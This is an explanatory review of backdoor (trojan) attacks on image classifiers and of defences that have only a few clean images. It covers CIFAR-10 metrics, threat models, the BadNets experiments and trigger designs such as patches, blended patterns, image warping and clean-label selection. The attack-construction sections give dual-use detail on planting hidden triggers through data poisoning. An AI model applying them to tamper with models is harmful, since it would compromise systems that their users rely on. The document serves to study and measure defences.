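# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers and defence with few clean samples

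## Backdoors in image classifiers and how they are measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it produce an output chosen by the attacker when a trigger is present. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small patch of pixels in one corner, a faint pattern over the whole picture, or a real object such as a pair of sunglasses. The model works as its owner expects on pictures without the trigger, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The earliest demonstrations on neural networks date from 2017, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021).

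The risk comes from how people obtain models. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that many developers download unverified datasets or trained networks, or pay a third party to do the training. Someone who receives a model this way often lacks the full training data, but may have a few trusted images of their own, sometimes only one per class. Many researchers have studied how much those images help in finding or removing a backdoor.

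### A ten-class classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Backdoor researchers very often use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images, 5,000 from each class, and 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class.

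Nobody knows how to write out the steps for recognising a cat, so programmers collect correctly labelled images, called the training set, and fit a formula to them. They then measure the formula's accuracy on test images they kept out of training, which shows how well it works on new pictures.

A computer stores each CIFAR-10 image as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) builds a simple classifier that multiplies these numbers by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, to get a score for each of the ten classes. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Even this simple classifier has 30,720 weights. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels across the training set, and training adjusts the weights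 until the loss is low.

A neural network stacks many such steps in layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It adds up numbers from the layer before, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on the result. Networks for images mostly use small filters that slide across the picture. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where some pattern occurs. In an example from another lecture in the Stanford course, by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), six filters of 75 weights each turn a CIFAR-sized image into six maps of 28 × 28 numbers. Backdoor papers use "neuron" and "channel" loosely. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022), for example, deleting a "neuron" can cut off a whole channel.

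Fine-tuning trains a finished network further, usually on a much smaller set of images, and slightly adjusts its existing weights. A defender can fine-tune on trustworthy images in the hope that this will weaken the backdoor.

### Triggers, labels and poisoning rates

Suppose an attacker wants the CIFAR-10 classifier to output "truck" for any picture that contains a small white square. The square is the trigger and "truck" is the target label. The direct method is to take some of the training images, paste the square onto them and change their labels to "truck". The poisoning rate is the share of training images the attacker has altered:

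$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{altered training images}}{\text{all training images}}$$

Chai and Chen's experiments use a poisoning rate of 5%, which on CIFAR-10 means that 2,500 of the 50,000 training images contain the trigger square. Wu and colleagues test rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images.

The training procedure can stay unchanged. Guo and colleagues write the loss on a poisoned training set as the sum of one part over the ordinary images with their correct labels and another over the altered images with the labels the attacker gave them. Training lowers the ordinary part by fitting the differences between cats and ships, and it lowers the altered part by learning to associate the square with "truck". Since the square rarely appears in ordinary pictures, the network can do both with little effect on its normal performance.

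This is a dirty-label attack, which gives altered images a false label. A person looking through the training set might notice a frog labelled "truck". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of trucks, so the labels remain correct. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes clean-label attacks as more realistic, because the attacker often has no control over labelling, but says they typically need more altered images.

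Poisoning percentages for the two kinds of attack are not always comparable, because some are shares of the whole training set and others are shares of one class. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes an early clean-label experiment on handwritten digits in which the attacker altered 30% of the images of the digit 3. Thirty per cent of one CIFAR-10 class would be 1,500 images, or 3% of the training set. Guo and colleagues therefore define a separate "class poisoning ratio" for the share within one class. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the training set, so a clean-label attack confined to the target class can poison at most 10% of the set, and would have to alter every image in the class to do so.

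### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are slightly changed pictures that an honestly trained classifier gets wrong. The attacker in that case changes only the picture, after training is over, and exploits a weakness that was there already. With a backdoor the attacker creates the weakness. NIST accordingly describes backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training data and test data: the trigger has to go into the training images and then, later, into the picture that the attacker wants misclassified. (An attacker who does the training, or who edits the weights of a finished model, can reach the same result by other routes.)

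Backdoor triggers and adversarial examples can be hard for a defender to tell apart. Many defences rely on trigger reconstruction, which searches for a small image change that makes the model misclassify and uses it as an estimate of the real trigger. Chai and Chen use such a search and acknowledge that it may find either the actual trigger or a different pattern with a similar effect. Models without backdoors also have adversarial examples, so a successful search does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor.

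Poisoning can also aim to make a model worse overall, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The damage usually shows up in standard performance measures such as accuracy, whereas a backdoor attack succeeds only if those measures stay normal. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice than availability poisoning because it changes the output on a few images that the attacker picked in advance. Unlike a backdoor attack, it involves no trigger that the attacker could add to a new image.

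### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Write f(x) for the label the classifier f outputs on image x, y for the correct label, T(x) for the same image with the trigger added, and t for the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images classified correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } f(x) = y}{\text{number of test images}}$$

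The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of triggered images with } f(T(x)) = t}{\text{number of triggered images}}$$

An attacker wants both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) to be high. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), one group of backdoored classifiers averaged 91.3% clean accuracy with an ASR of 97.8%. For comparison, Wu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 for a PreAct-ResNet18, a common mid-sized network, trained without a backdoor.

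A defender wants high clean accuracy and low ASR, and has to consider the two together. A network that never outputs "truck" has an ASR of zero, but it also misclassifies every real truck, which lowers clean accuracy by up to ten points.

The ASR formula doesn't specify which test images receive the trigger, and papers differ on whether to include images that already belong to the target class. If the target class is "truck", a classifier may label a triggered picture of a truck as "truck" whether or not the trigger has any effect. Guo and colleagues leave the target class out, as does the more recent *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), defines ASR over the whole test set, and the 2019 digit experiment also averaged over all test digits.

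Suppose the clean network, which has no backdoor and 93.65% accuracy, ignores the white square and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes. It labels about 936 of the 1,000 test trucks "truck". It gets about 570 of the other 9,000 images wrong, and labels a ninth of those, about 64, "truck" as well. Over all 10,000 images, the ASR is (936 + 64) / 10,000, or 10%. Over the 9,000 non-target images, it is 64 / 9,000, or 0.7%.

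*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) counts successes only among non-target images that the model did not already assign the target label before the attack, but divides by the size of the whole test set. On CIFAR-10, a flawless attack would score just under 90%.

| Images counted (CIFAR-10) | Honest model | Flawless attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 test images | about 10% | 100% |
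| The 9,000 non-target images | about 0.7% | 100% |
| Successes among the 9,000, divided by 10,000 | 0% | just under 90% |

For a strong attack, it hardly matters whether ASR is measured on the whole test set or only on non-target images, since 98% on non-target images becomes about 98.2% with the trucks included. The choice matters more when ASR is low, which is where researchers judge defences. Chai and Chen expect a healthy model with c classes to have an ASR of about 1/c, so they call a removal successful once ASR falls below 1.5/c, or 15% on CIFAR-10. That threshold corresponds to 1,500 hits on the 10,000 test images. If about 936 of those hits are real trucks, the remaining 564 are about 6% of the non-target images. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) sets the threshold at 20% instead, so a defence that left an ASR of 17% would succeed by its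 standard but fail by Chai and Chen's.

Some papers define ASR in words that fit either count. *NT-ML* (2025), for instance, defines it as "the proportion of poisoned samples predicted as the target class". If a paper reports an ASR of 1% or 2% after a defence that kept clean accuracy high, it almost certainly left out the target class, because a working classifier could not score that low with the trucks included. A reported 10% may mean either that the backdoor is gone or that it still works on one picture in ten.

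A low ASR also doesn't mean that triggered images get the correct label. A triggered frog classified as "ship" still counts as a success for the defence. Wu and colleagues add robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their original, correct label. They state that ASR and robust accuracy can never sum to more than 1, but this holds only if images from the target class are excluded. With trucks included, the honest network would have an ASR of 10% and a robust accuracy of 93.65%, which sum to 103.65%.

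### How small a clean set is

A clean set is the images available to the defender that are believed to be correctly labelled and free of triggers. It matters most for a post-training defence, which is applied to a finished model by someone who did not control its training. Such a defence usually aims for removal, also called purification, which means changing the model so that its trigger no longer works while preserving clean accuracy.

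Authors usually state the size of the clean set as a percentage of the training set, which makes it sound smaller than it is. The fine-tuning defences in Wu and colleagues' benchmark get 5%. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, as many as the attacker alters at a 5% poisoning rate. *NT-ML* tests clean sets from 1% to 10%, and *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) uses 1% by default, or 500 images. In the stricter sense, a few-shot defence has a handful of clean images per class and a one-shot defence has one, which is ten images in all on CIFAR-10.

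| Clean set on CIFAR-10 | Images | Per class | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the training set | 2,500 | 250 | 1 point |
| 1% of the training set | 500 | 50 | 2 points |
| One image per class | 10 | 1 | 16 points |

Small clean sets cause two problems, of which overfitting is the more familiar. A network has far more weights than ten pictures can determine, so further training can fit those ten perfectly while making the network worse on everything else. Chai and Chen note that long fine-tuning on a small subset usually has this result. Stopping early is safer for clean accuracy but may leave the backdoor intact, since clean pictures contain no trigger and leave training little to correct. In one case that Wu and colleagues examined, a clean-label attack at a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean set correctly before any fine-tuning.

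A small clean set also makes measurements noisy, which affects some defences that look for suspicious neurons by measuring the network's average behaviour on that set. The last column of the table gives the standard error for a share whose true value is one half, assuming the images are drawn at random. With 2,500 images a defender can tell 50% from 55%, but with ten the measured share moves in steps of ten points and a real signal is easily lost. Chai and Chen observed this with an earlier method that slightly disturbs a network's neurons and records which labels it outputs. With enough clean images, the disturbed network's outputs were heavily skewed towards the attacker's target label, but with ten they were spread almost evenly over the classes, and the method removed the backdoor much less well.

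*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a defence that works during training, using a few clean images as seeds to help sort the training set into trustworthy and suspect parts. With 100 seed images, it brought the ASR of four attacks on CIFAR-10 below 2%, at about 93% clean accuracy. With ten, the results depended on the attack, and the defence failed in two different ways. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the picture, the ASR was 99.1% even though clean accuracy was 92.5%. Against a simple patch, the ASR was zero but clean accuracy fell to 80.6%. That is roughly what one would expect of a network that had stopped outputting the target label, though the two figures alone cannot confirm this. The defence still worked well against a clean-label attack, with an ASR of 3.6% and clean accuracy of 93.0%.

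## What attacker and defender are assumed to know and control

The defence in that last experiment works only for someone who runs the training and has the whole training set, so a person who downloads a finished classifier can't use it. Researchers therefore start by defining a threat model, a list of what the attacker and the defender each know and can change.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker can put a backdoor into a classifier by altering some of its training images, running the training, or editing the weights of a finished network. Guo and colleagues sort attacks by who does the training. Under full control, the attacker trains the network, as when a company without enough computing power hires a malicious contractor. This attacker can poison images, change labels and write a loss function that makes the backdoor easier to plant. Under partial control, an honest party trains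 the network and the attacker can alter only the data, perhaps by posting altered pictures online and waiting for the trainer to collect them.

Under partial control, a trainer may detect a dirty-label attack by its false labels, but Guo and colleagues observe that papers on such attacks usually ignore this possibility. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) is an exception. It assumes that victims scrape images from the web, accept uploads and pay crowd workers for labels, but probably also filter out suspicious images. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker can change a dataset in any way before releasing it, but doesn't know which network or loss function the victim will use.

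Editing the weights directly gets less attention. Guo and colleagues set it aside as inflexible and of limited interest, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, mention it in a footnote about an attacker who intercepts a trained model and changes its parameters. It still matters to a defender because it requires no poisoned training images, so a search of the training set would find nothing. Abbasi and colleagues list altered checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's weights, as one of the main routes for an attack. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, identify another route, malicious code in the software libraries that developers use for training. They consider this the easiest route for an attacker, who needs no access to the data or the network's design and could reach the most victims.

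Wang and colleagues divide attackers into three levels:

- A basic attacker can add poisoned images to the training set, but cannot see the images already there or touch the training process.
- An advanced attacker also wants to escape human inspectors or existing defences. This attacker has enough data to train a stand-in classifier, or full control of the victim's training, or both.
- An adaptive attacker has full control of training and full knowledge of the defence.

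Wang and colleagues call full control a particularly significant assumption because it holds in only a few situations, such as when there is a malicious insider or contractor. Their levels also tie knowledge to control, but someone who can only poison a public dataset can still read a published defence and design a trigger to survive it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* includes tests against attackers who know of the defence, although its basic threat model gives them access only to data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that only about 58% of the defences they surveyed considered attackers who adapt to them.

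### The acceptance test

A user who doesn't fully trust the trainer will at least check the model's accuracy. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, turned this check into a formal condition. The user chooses the network's architecture and receives trained weights Θ′ from the trainer. The user then measures accuracy A on held-out images and accepts the model only if

$$A(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*$$

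The threshold a\* might come from the user's knowledge of the task, a simpler model the user trained in-house, or a contract. The attacker has to reach it without seeing the held-out images. The attacker also wants every image with the trigger to get a different label than an honestly trained model would give it. Because the user has fixed the architecture, the attacker cannot attach a separate trigger detector and has to find weights that let the same network both classify images and detect the trigger.

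A model can pass the test whatever it does with triggered images. Using more held-out images measures clean accuracy more precisely but doesn't help the user detect the backdoor. With very few images, even the accuracy estimate is unreliable. If the user has ten images and requires at least nine correct answers, a network with a true accuracy of 80% will pass about 38% of the time. With 500 images and the same 90% threshold, it would almost never pass.

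Gu and colleagues also consider a user who downloads a trained model and adapts it to a new task (transfer learning). The user might refine all the weights, or replace and retrain only the last few layers. The backdoor has to survive changes that the attacker doesn't control, and the adapted model must still be accurate on the new task. The new task may not include the original target label, so the attack counts as a success if the adapted model classifies triggered images differently from an honestly trained model adapted in the same way. Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to Swedish ones.

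A user who outsources training typically has the training data but lacks computing power, while a user who downloads a model may have very little data.

### What the defender can see and change

Abad and colleagues classify defences by when they start. Before training, the defender can clean the dataset and choose the architecture. During training, the defender controls the data, the weights and every setting. Nearly 60% of the defences in their survey are post-training, meaning they start from the finished model, and 33% work during training.

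Other defences check each incoming picture for a trigger once the classifier is in use. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, rule this out for safety-critical systems because the developer must find the problem before a real user is attacked.

Defenders also differ in their access to the model. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if the defender can read the weights and the outputs of individual neurons, and black-box if the defender can see only the model's inputs and outputs. Abad and colleagues reserve "white-box" for a defender who also has the training data, and call one who has the weights but no training data "gray-box". Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning the network or deleting neurons requires access to the weights, because both methods change the network. A customer who has only an online service or a sealed program can look for a backdoor, filter input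 images, or stop using the model, but cannot repair it.

Post-training defenders usually know very little about the attack. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know whether an attack took place and has no information about the trigger. Chai and Chen also withhold the target label, as does *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Knowing the trigger would make removal much easier, because the defender could paste it onto clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the network until it ignored the trigger.

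Some defences depend on more knowledge than this. Wang and colleagues object that many detectors assume a particular type of trigger and may fail on others, and Gao and colleagues criticise methods that need to know the trigger's size. The defender in *DeBackdoor* is in between, and knows a few general kinds of trigger, such as patches, blended patterns and warped images, but no details of the attack.

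### Removal as a formal problem

Guo and colleagues require "harmless" removal: an ASR close to zero at little cost in clean accuracy. In mathematical terms, let θ be the weights of the suspect model and D a set of n clean images with correct labels. A removal method R uses both to produce new weights θ′ = R(θ, D). The defender wants the method that solves

$$\min_R\ \text{ASR}(f_{\theta'}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CA}(f_\theta) - \text{CA}(f_{\theta'}) \leq \varepsilon$$

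where CA is clean accuracy and ε is the largest loss of accuracy that the defender will tolerate. On CIFAR-10, ε needs to be well below ten points, or a network that simply never outputs "truck" would qualify. Wang and colleagues ask for high robust accuracy as well.

The defender wants to minimise ASR but cannot calculate it, because it depends on the trigger and the target label, and the defender knows neither. Researchers can report ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender has to minimise something else that should fall along with ASR, such as the model's errors on images with a reconstructed trigger.

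The constraint is easier to check, but only as precisely as n images allow. With ten images, the model could lose ten points of accuracy without the defender noticing. The defender also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, so a removal method will sometimes run on a clean model. Removal then has no benefit, and ε is the loss of accuracy the defender is willing to risk.

### How many clean images papers assume

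Many authors assume that the defender can collect a small clean set covering every class, but its size varies widely. Chai and Chen try sizes from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, down to ten images. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, give every defence they compare 5% of the training data. Wei and colleagues and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also use 5%, in line with earlier work.

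*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) describes 1% as "an extremely small amount of clean data". *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses 1% for the defences it tests. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) reports that its method still performed well with 100 clean images.

| Clean set | Equivalent on CIFAR-10 | Papers |
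|---|---|---|
| 10% of training data | 5,000 images | Chai and Chen, largest set tested |
| 5% | 2,500 | Li and colleagues; Wei and colleagues; *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* |
| 1% | 500 | Wu and Wang; Lee and colleagues |
| 100 images | 100 | *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* |
| One image per class | 10 | Chai and Chen, smallest set tested |
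| A few images from the vendor | No fixed number | Popovic and colleagues |
| None | 0 | Wang and colleagues, for detection; *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, during training |

The two papers in the last row assume different defenders. Wang and colleagues' defender can look for a backdoor using only the model, but needs a few clean images to remove it. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the defender controls the training and has the whole training set, which may be poisoned, but has no extra images.

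A percentage also doesn't show how many images there are of each class. ImageNet has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, so one per cent of it is over 10,000 images but only about a dozen per class. That is closer to the few-shot setting than to the 50 per class that Wu and Wang use on CIFAR-10, where they have 500 images in total.

### Why clean images might be scarce

Wang and colleagues note that a defender may have no access to the training set because the developer treats it as proprietary, or because the model belongs to a legacy system whose training data is "long forgotten". Privacy can also limit access. In collaborative learning, several parties train a shared model but keep their own data private, and Gao and colleagues note that even a small trigger-free validation set is then hard to get. They add that collecting and labelling images can be expensive and require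 expertise, which is often why people adapt an existing model.

Popovic and colleagues describe the most specific case, in which a developer building a safety-critical system gets a classifier from an outside supplier and can run it but not inspect it. The supplier keeps the training data and sends a few clean images so the developer can check that the model works. The supplier is also the attacker in this threat model, so the defender relies on the attacker to provide images that are actually clean.

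The *DeBackdoor* case is a good argument for detecting backdoors with few images, but not for removing them, because a developer who cannot open the program cannot change its weights. The argument for few-shot removal requires a defender who has the whole network but very few images, such as someone who has downloaded an openly available model for an unusual task.

Most of these reasons also explain only why the defender lacks the *original training data*, not why the defender couldn't find other pictures of the same things. If a training set of trucks and frogs is secret, the defender can still photograph other trucks and frogs. Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic for widely shared models, and suggest that defenders use new images with similar characteristics instead. Chai and Chen's definition already allows such images.

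### Who needs a post-training defence

Wei and colleagues state explicitly that the clean set is too small to train a new model from scratch, a condition other papers often leave implicit. The condition matters because a defender with plenty of trusted images and enough computing power could discard the suspect model and train another. Gao and colleagues recommend this for critical systems, with the provider collecting the data and training the model in-house.

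Li and colleagues, like Chai and Chen, describe a defender who outsourced a model and has only a small clean set. But in the outsourcing arrangement that Gao and colleagues describe, the customer supplies the training data, and so has many images but is short of computing power. The small clean set makes sense if the contractor also collected the data, or if the defender downloaded the model.

Computing power can be a limit. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training an image network often took weeks on many processors, and Wu and Wang also give heavy computation as the reason for outsourcing training. This argument applies much more to large networks than to those trained on CIFAR-10, which researchers use for most few-image experiments, because training a CIFAR-10 network from scratch takes little computing power.

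A defender might also avoid the problem by using other models. Wang and colleagues assume that no clean classifier exists for the same task, since otherwise the defender could use it. Gao and colleagues suggest getting models from several unrelated suppliers and accepting only the majority answer, because they consider independent attackers unlikely to choose the same trigger. This requires no clean images, but the user has to obtain and run several models.

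General-purpose models have made Wang and colleagues' assumption harder to justify for everyday objects. CLIP is a public network, trained on captioned images, that can classify pictures without further training for the task. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses it as a "weak but clean classifier" to help separate poisoned training images from the rest. Even where CLIP classified only 7.5% of images correctly, the defence reduced ASR to 0.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. However, the defender must trust CLIP, and Abbasi and colleagues list compromised pre-trained networks among the ways a backdoor can get in.

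Having many clean images also protects the defender less if they use the suspect model to train a new one. Lee and colleagues studied distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to imitate an existing network's outputs. Their attacker controls the original model's training, finds a pattern that already occurs in many ordinary images, and gives those images the target label. The student's clean images also contain the pattern, so the student learns to copy the original model's response to it. On ImageNet, this backdoor had an ASR of 95% to 99% in the students, while four conventional backdoors, whose triggers never appeared in the clean images, had an ASR below 1%. Training a replacement without the suspect model's outputs would avoid this transfer.

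### Is a limit of ten images realistic?

A defender could probably get more than ten images for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, since one person could photograph or label several hundred in a day or two. Anyone who plans to use a classifier, whether clean or repaired, also needs enough images to check its accuracy, and ten are too few for that.

The limit on clean images is more plausible where each label needs a specialist or where some classes are rare. A hospital might have thousands of scans of common conditions but only two or three of an unusual one, so the defender could count on only two or three images in every class. The images also have to be trustworthy. A defender can download thousands of pictures, but they may come from the same websites where an attacker leaves poisoned ones, and a person checking them by eye can miss a faint trigger. The defender may have far fewer pictures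 that they took themselves or can vouch for.

Assuming a few clean images per class is therefore reasonable for some specialised tasks, and with hundreds of classes those images can still add up to a large clean set. A total of ten images for a classifier of animals and vehicles is better understood as a stress test. Chai and Chen call it "an extreme one-shot setting" and also use larger clean sets.

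## Attack experiments on image classifiers

After defining the acceptance test, Gu and colleagues built backdoored classifiers to see whether such classifiers could pass it. They experimented first with handwritten digits, then with US traffic signs, and finally with transfer to Swedish signs.

### The BadNets experiments

The digit classifier was a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of grey 28-by-28-pixel images. Trained without the attack, it had an accuracy of 99.5%. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies of some training images, gave them false labels and retrained the network. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points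 and sometimes fell slightly. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

In another version, the trigger made the network output the digit in the image plus one, so the network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. The average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, and the attack failed on only 0.56% of triggered images. This backdoor has no single target label, so a defender who looks for one suspicious class could miss it.

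The attack still worked when triggered copies made up 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images.

The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images of US signs in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The network found the sign in each picture and classified it. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified stop signs as speed limits 90.3% of the time with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor.

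With the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a loss that those averages don't show. A user who checked each class separately and knew what accuracy to expect might have rejected that model.

Gu and colleagues also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and tested the network on a single photograph of it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

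For the transfer test, Gu and colleagues retrained the last three layers of the backdoored US model on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. In the last layer they didn't retrain, they had found three groups of neurons that became active in the US model only when the trigger was present. These neurons also responded to the trigger in the Swedish model. They also tested whether amplifying the signals into these neurons before the transfer would strengthen the attack.

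| Starting point for the Swedish model | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the clean model's accuracy by 2.5 points, perhaps because the sticker covers part of the sign, and the backdoored model's by 13.3 points. The backdoor therefore survived but was much weaker, since most triggered signs still got the correct label. Amplification strengthened the attack but lowered accuracy on clean images, and with 100-fold amplification the drop would be hard to hide.

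*Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020) describes a "latent" backdoor, whose target is a class that the original model doesn't have but that a later user may add, such as a particular employee in a face-recognition system. The attacker trains the model so that, at some inner layer, a triggered image produces nearly the same numbers as a real picture of the target. If the user adds the target class and leaves the layers up to that point unchanged, the backdoor becomes active. Until then, the model has no output label that a defender could identify as the target.

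### What different triggers change in the image

Many defences assume that a trigger is small, the same in every image, or visible to a person, or that the poisoned images have false labels. Attackers have designed triggers that break each assumption. In the formulas below, x is the original image, t is a pattern of the same size, and T(x) is the triggered image.

**Patch.** A patch replaces the pixels in one region and leaves the rest alone. If m is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, then for each pixel

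$$T(x) = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

The white square and the sticky note are both patches. A patch is usually small, fixed and visible, which makes it easier for most defences to handle. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many classical methods for cleaning data or reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that vary from image to image. A patch can be too small for a person to notice. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes attacks that change one pixel by 75 on a scale of 255.

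**Blended pattern.** The attacker mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image:

$$T(x) = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,t$$

*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) blends the trigger pattern into the image with a weight λ of 0.15. A pixel with a value of 200 then becomes 185 if the pattern's value there is 100. Nearly every pixel changes, which breaks the small-trigger assumption behind defences that search for the smallest region able to change the label.

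For a **pattern optimised against the network**, T(x) = x + t, and the attacker finds t by searching for a faint pattern that already pushes many images towards the target label in a network trained without poisoning. Poisoning then strengthens an existing weakness, so this kind of backdoor overlaps with adversarial examples. The pattern can be very faint, which violates the assumption that the trigger is visible. Sun and colleagues found that it worked relatively well with few poisoned images, but they had computed it on a network trained on the entire clean training set, which many attackers wouldn't have. Part of the measured ASR may also come from the weakness that existed before poisoning, which researchers can check only by testing the same pattern on a model without a backdoor.

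**Sinusoidal signal.** The attacker adds a wave of brightness that looks like faint vertical stripes. For the pixel in row i and column j of an image w pixels wide,

$$T(x)_{i,j} = x_{i,j} + \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{w}\right)$$

where f is the number of waves across the picture and Δ is their strength. The stripes cover the whole image, so the trigger isn't small. Barni and colleagues used them in early clean-label attacks, which also removed the false labels.

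**Image warping.** WaNet, an attack that Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, bends the picture slightly and adds no pattern. Each pixel p takes its colour from a nearby position:

$$T(x)(p) = x\big(p + d(p)\big)$$

The displacement d varies smoothly over the picture and is too slight for most people to notice, which breaks the assumption that the trigger is visible. The same bending rule applies to every image, but it changes the pixels much more along the edge of a truck than in a plain blue sky. A defender who searches for one pattern to paste onto every picture therefore won't find an exact one. Reducing the number of colours has a similar effect. BppAttack, for example, leaves 32 levels of each colour instead of 256.

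Some attacks use a different trigger for every image. In the simplest form, the triggered image is T(x) = x + g(x), where x is the original image and g is a second network that the attacker trains to produce a pattern for each image. Abbasi and colleagues describe a 2020 attack of this type by Nguyen and Tran, in which a pattern made for one image cannot be reused on another. Most trigger reconstruction methods assume a fixed trigger, and this attack violates that assumption.

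### Clean-label attacks

Clean-label attacks are difficult because they alter only images of the target class. If an attacker pastes a white square onto ordinary pictures of trucks, the network can already recognise the trucks by their wheels and outlines, so it is unlikely to learn to link the square to the label. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard solution to earlier work that made the poisoned images hard to classify by their normal features. The network then learns to rely on the trigger because it is the easiest clue to the correct label. Another type of attack alters pictures of trucks so slightly that they still look normal, but makes their features inside the network resemble those of triggered images from other classes. The visible trigger therefore never appears in the training set.

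An attacker can also look for images that are already hard to classify. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared random selection with several ways of choosing images that a network often misclassifies during training. They altered 500 images, which is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and a tenth of the target class.

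| Clean-label trigger on CIFAR-10 | ASR, random images | ASR, best selection |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.2% | 82.1% |
| Blended pattern | 53.4% | 84.9% |
| Fewer levels of blue | 1.4% | 82.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 94% to 95% in all the experiments. The subtle change to the blue channel had almost no effect on randomly chosen images, but on selected images it worked about as well as the patch. These attack success rates are still well below the 99% typical of dirty-label attacks that poison far more images.

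Checking labels cannot reveal a clean-label attack, because every label is correct. A person might notice the trigger if the same square appears in hundreds of truck images, so attackers often combine clean labels with a faint trigger.

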